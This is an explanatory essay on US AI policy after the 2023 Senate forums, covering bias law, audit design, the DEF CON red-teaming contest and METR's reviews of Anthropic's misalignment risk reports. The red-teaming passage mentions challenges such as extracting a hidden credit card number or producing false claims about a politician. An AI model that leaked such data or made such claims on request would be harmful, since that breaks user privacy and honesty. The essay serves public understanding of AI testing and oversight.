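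American civil rights law already applies to decisions made with software. An employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by blaming an algorithm. But applicants often don't know that a company used one, and even those who know can't see how it treated everyone else. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent in 2022 after she lost an apartment because of a low score. The company settled for about $2.3 million in late 2024, without admitting wrongdoing. Existing law can work, but this case took more than two years and depended on Louis finding out about the score. Rules "in the front end" would require the company to check for discrimination before anyone applied.

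A law against bias would also have to define bias, which is difficult. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and that 20 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another would default. In each group, the software catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags are defaulters. Although these rates are the same for both groups, the software wrongly flags 4 of the 80 people who would have repaid in the first group, or 5%, and 10 of the 50 in the second, or 20%. A reliable borrower in the second group is therefore four times as likely to be flagged.

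Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the software stops making mistakes. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that whenever groups have different rates of default, an imperfect test cannot be equal on all of these measures at once. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters most for loans, jobs or medical care. This is a good reason to write the rules carefully and not to leave the choice to vendors, who would otherwise make it without telling anyone.

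Later events strengthened Wiley's case for binding law. In March 2024 the Biden administration required federal agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights, and to stop using it if they could not meet certain standards. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that policy on his first day back in office in January 2025, although a replacement policy kept some of the testing. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without proof of intent. Most bias in algorithms is of this kind. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2024, would have written stronger protections into law, but it died at the end of that year's session.

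### Chowdhury on doing both

News accounts include very little of what Chowdhury said in the room, and none gives the topic of her three minutes of speaking time. Most of her published comments on the day are about the atmosphere. "That's probably the worst wedding to try to do seating for," she told reporters, noting that Musk and Zuckerberg sat at opposite ends of the table and did not interact. She found the discussion productive overall, according to GovTech.

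Chowdhury had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Musk fired her, according to a Time profile by Perrigo, Campbell and colleagues (2023). One of the team's projects shows how she came to her views on testing. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Chowdhury's team tested it and found a 4% difference in favor of white people and an 8% difference in favor of women. Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically, then offered prizes to outsiders who could find other biases in the software.

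The public had noticed something the company's own staff had missed. In August 2023, a month before the forum, Chowdhury tried the same approach on a much larger scale at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where her organization helped run a red-teaming contest with support from the White House. Over three days, 2,244 people had more than 17,000 conversations with eight companies' language models, trying to make them misbehave. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make false claims about a politician.

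A contest like this is good at finding problems that a small team of engineers would not think of, because the participants speak different languages and know different subjects. But their success rate is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would encounter these problems, because the participants chose their own challenges and were trying to cause failures. A volunteer with 50 minutes at a laptop is also unlikely to discover whether a model could help a skilled biologist make a weapon.

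Chowdhury gave her fullest account of what Congress should do in testimony to the House of Representatives in June and December 2023, in which she asked for work on present harms and future risks together. In June she asked the House science committee for independent researchers to have access to AI models, and for funding and legal protection for people who red-team them. She also proposed a new public body that would supply technical expertise to existing regulators but have no regulatory powers of its own.

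Working on both problems at once makes sense for much of this list. Someone testing a model for racial bias and someone testing whether it helps with cyberattacks both need access to it, and neither wants the company to sue them. A law that gave them access and protected them from such lawsuits would help both, and senators could vote for it without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

The two kinds of testing have less in common beyond that. Testing for weapons risks may require security clearances and specialized laboratories, while testing for bias in hiring requires employment records and people who understand discrimination law. A public body with a fixed budget would have to decide how many experts of each kind to hire, and Chowdhury's three requests do not settle that.

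## Who should test AI, and whether extreme risks crowded out present harms

Many guests at the September forum apparently agreed with Chowdhury that outsiders should test AI systems. The anonymous attendee who spoke to Jalonick and O'Brien saw broad support for "some kind of independent assessments." Raji, however, said that audits caused the most tension.

Both accounts could be true, because "some kind of" is vague. An independent assessment could mean one by a consultant whom the company hires, who sees only what the company allows and whose results stay private, or one by a government inspector who arrives unannounced and publishes the results. Companies that had signed the voluntary commitments had already promised to bring in outside experts, so supporting the general idea committed them to nothing new. People disagree more about who picks the experts and what happens if they find a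 fault. Raji studies these questions, so she may have noticed disagreements that another guest would have missed.

### What an independent audit needs

A year before the forum, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared how auditors work in fields such as accounting, food safety and medicine, and asked what lessons they offered for AI. *Outsider Oversight* defines an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and how someone has said it should behave.

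An auditor first needs a standard. Raji and colleagues think "Is there bias?" is too vague a question. They would rather ask, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. Even a written standard leaves room for judgment. In one study they cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made inspections more consistent.

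Strong evidence from other industries shows that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. In a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them instead of the factory they were inspecting. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their work, so payment may explain only part of the improvement. Raji and colleagues want a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a shared fund to pay.

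Auditors also need access to the product. Raji and colleagues consider poor access the most significant weakness in AI auditing. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, the auditors reviewed documents about only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Companies often object that more access would expose trade secrets. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition through an interface that lets it measure how well a company's model performs without taking possession of it.

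An auditor with access to a system can still miss a problem by not testing for it. Before 2019, NIST's regular face recognition tests did not measure differences between racial groups, even though outside researchers had already found such differences in commercial products. When NIST did measure them, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. This is one reason Raji and colleagues want civil rights groups, journalists and law firms, as well as academics, to be able to qualify as auditors.

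People who investigate a company without its permission also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it targets ads, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues suggest professional standards that would limit auditors' liability. Under those standards, an auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose their credentials.

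Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing ads, but it took repeated audits to show that the discrimination was continuing. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audits, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply to see it. They point to a compromise in accounting, where the US oversight board finds defects in audit firms and keeps some of them secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

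New York City has shown how much enforcement matters. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers had so much discretion to decide whether it applied to them that outsiders could not tell who was breaking it.

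All this costs money. One study put the average cost of complying with American financial reporting rules at $2.2 million per listed company, more than a startup could easily pay. AI also changes faster than most things auditors inspect. If a company updates a model the week after an audit, the results may no longer apply.

### The objection that audits help the companies

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that audits leave underfunded outsiders to police giant companies. The companies decide what to release and when, and the outsiders then have to find and prove any faults. Governments are often short of auditors too. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that would have required companies to assess their automated decisions, called for only 75 new staff at the Federal Trade Commission.

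A shared fund would help with funding, but West also objects to where the burden of proof falls. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas AI companies can usually sell first and wait for complaints. If the law treated AI more like medicine, a failed audit could keep a product off the market. Raji is closer to West than their disagreement about audits suggests, since *Outsider Oversight* concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

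### Outsiders inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried several ways of checking an AI company's work. In May 2026, it found that a report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

The next review assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They worked only from Anthropic's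 internal report. The company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

Anthropic then gave outside evaluators much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's report for a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

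The public could check less of this work than before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. This is much better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

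By the criteria in *Outsider Oversight*, METR had good access and some freedom to publish. But Anthropic gave that access voluntarily, no public authority set the standard, and no law required the company to act on the findings. METR was also looking for extreme risks. Its work does not help someone who suspects a hiring program rejected them unfairly, and the companies behind such programs have not given anyone comparable access.

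### How much attention extreme risks received

Raji said that extreme risks were less prominent at the September forum than she had expected, and that hype about AI's benefits was a bigger problem. Schumer's remarks to reporters outside fit her account fairly well. He began with benefits, such as fighting hunger and cancer, then listed the dangers, starting with bias and job losses and followed by "even the kinds of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room." He later gave a similar list in the same order. As a politician, he may have put familiar problems first because voters care about them. Miller lists the topics discussed that day as elections and deepfakes, high-risk uses, jobs, national security and privacy. Extinction isn't on the list, although Musk and Schmidt raised it.

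One later forum dealt mostly with extreme risks. Five others dealt largely with problems closer to the present, such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The fourth forum, on 1 November, covered AI in banking, health care, housing and hiring. Its topics included auditing, and its guests included Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made much the same argument as Raji, saying that some products, such as software that judges job applicants from video, may not work for anyone.

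Sixteen guests shared two hours, and many of the representatives, especially those from financial companies, focused on AI's benefits. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that there wasn't enough time to return to how bank algorithms can harm communities of color. That supports Raji's view, since discussion of AI's benefits took time away from discussion of present harms even at a meeting about risky uses.

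The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about extreme risks. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability that highly capable AI ends in disaster, along with a more hopeful number. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called for a pause in AI development, said that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. If he was right, most of the business guests were playing down the danger, the opposite of what they would do if they wanted talk of extinction to distract senators from present harms.

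People worried about extinction sometimes felt ignored too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a pause, complained of being shut down at the second forum, on innovation. Miller's list of topics for that session includes job losses and racial bias but not extinction. Other guests described the meeting as civil and thoughtful, and the complaint is hard to judge without a transcript.

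### What the senators wrote down

The Senate roadmap of May 2024 is better evidence of what the hosts took from all nine meetings. In it, they asked committees to make sure that existing laws apply to AI and to deal with any gaps or unintended harmful bias. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require testing of the most powerful models before release. They proposed no binding rule on bias or testing.

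The roadmap was much more specific about money. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, the same number a guest had mentioned in September. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Civil society organizations, including AI Now, answered with a shadow report arguing that the senators had listened too much to industry and had put off the binding rules that people needed. Their complaint is fair on bias, but people worried about extinction also got little more than requests for further study.

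Public hearings may not have been much better. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses promoted three ideas that senators often accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it. At one hearing, Altman said that AI might someday help cure cancer but that "our current systems aren't yet capable" of such things. Leach writes that senators often left out the caveat when they repeated claims like this.

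Leach's quotations support Raji's worry about hype and suggest that holding the September forum in public would not have solved it. Leach's evidence on who dominated the hearings is weaker. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen witnesses. But her appendix lists 21 people, with only eight in the technology industry alone. Adding academics with industry ties and former employees brings the total to 13. She also chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up. Russell made one of the most extravagant promises, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more while warning about its dangers.

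### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the focus on extreme risks make the broader claim that discussing these risks leaves less attention for present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday." The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* responded to it the following year.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants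 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

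One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance.

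These are good experiments, but they measure the effect of reading a few headlines once. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on housing discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple story of crowding out in individuals, but says they leave open whether it happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

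In news coverage, extreme risks do not seem to have crowded out present harms the way critics feared. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined English-language news in 27 countries and found that existential risks got only a small share of the coverage. Reporters wrote more about risks to society, legal rights, people's thinking and online safety. Environmental risks got even less coverage than existential ones.

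Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction argument in its strongest form. As they read it, critics claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy, steers debate toward the future and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet. They found little evidence for any of these effects. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, for example, and technology executives were already powerful. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

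Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the article is not a neutral assessment. Some of its evidence is also weak. The authors doubt that companies steer debate toward future risks, partly because Google apologized for biased images from its Gemini model, but a company can apologize for a scandal and still lobby against rules on bias. They admit that the two goals can conflict. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

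Several people on both sides think that choosing between present harms and extreme risks is a false choice. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or,'" and Okezue Bell, a guest at the eighth forum, recalled many people arguing there that tackling near-term problems would also help prevent long-term ones. This is a convincing reason to care about both, but lawmakers still have to decide which systems a law should cover.

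### What Congress has done since

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring independent audits of AI or dealing specifically with algorithmic bias, but it had acted on some other present harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

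The four host senators introduced a modest bill around the time of the second forum. It would have set up a program to pay outsiders who find flaws in AI systems and ordered reports on AI in finance and defense. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito proposed that NIST write voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators. The AI Civil Rights Act would go much further by requiring independent auditors to examine systems that could discriminate in areas such as jobs and housing. Markey reintroduced it in December 2025.

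The newest proposals are mainly about the most powerful models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That would partly meet West's objection, because these evaluators would have legal authority and would not depend on an invitation.

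None of the three proposals is mainly about bias, so critics could argue that attention has shifted to extreme risks, as they feared. But the proposals came well after the first AI Civil Rights Act failed in 2024, so they can't explain that failure. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
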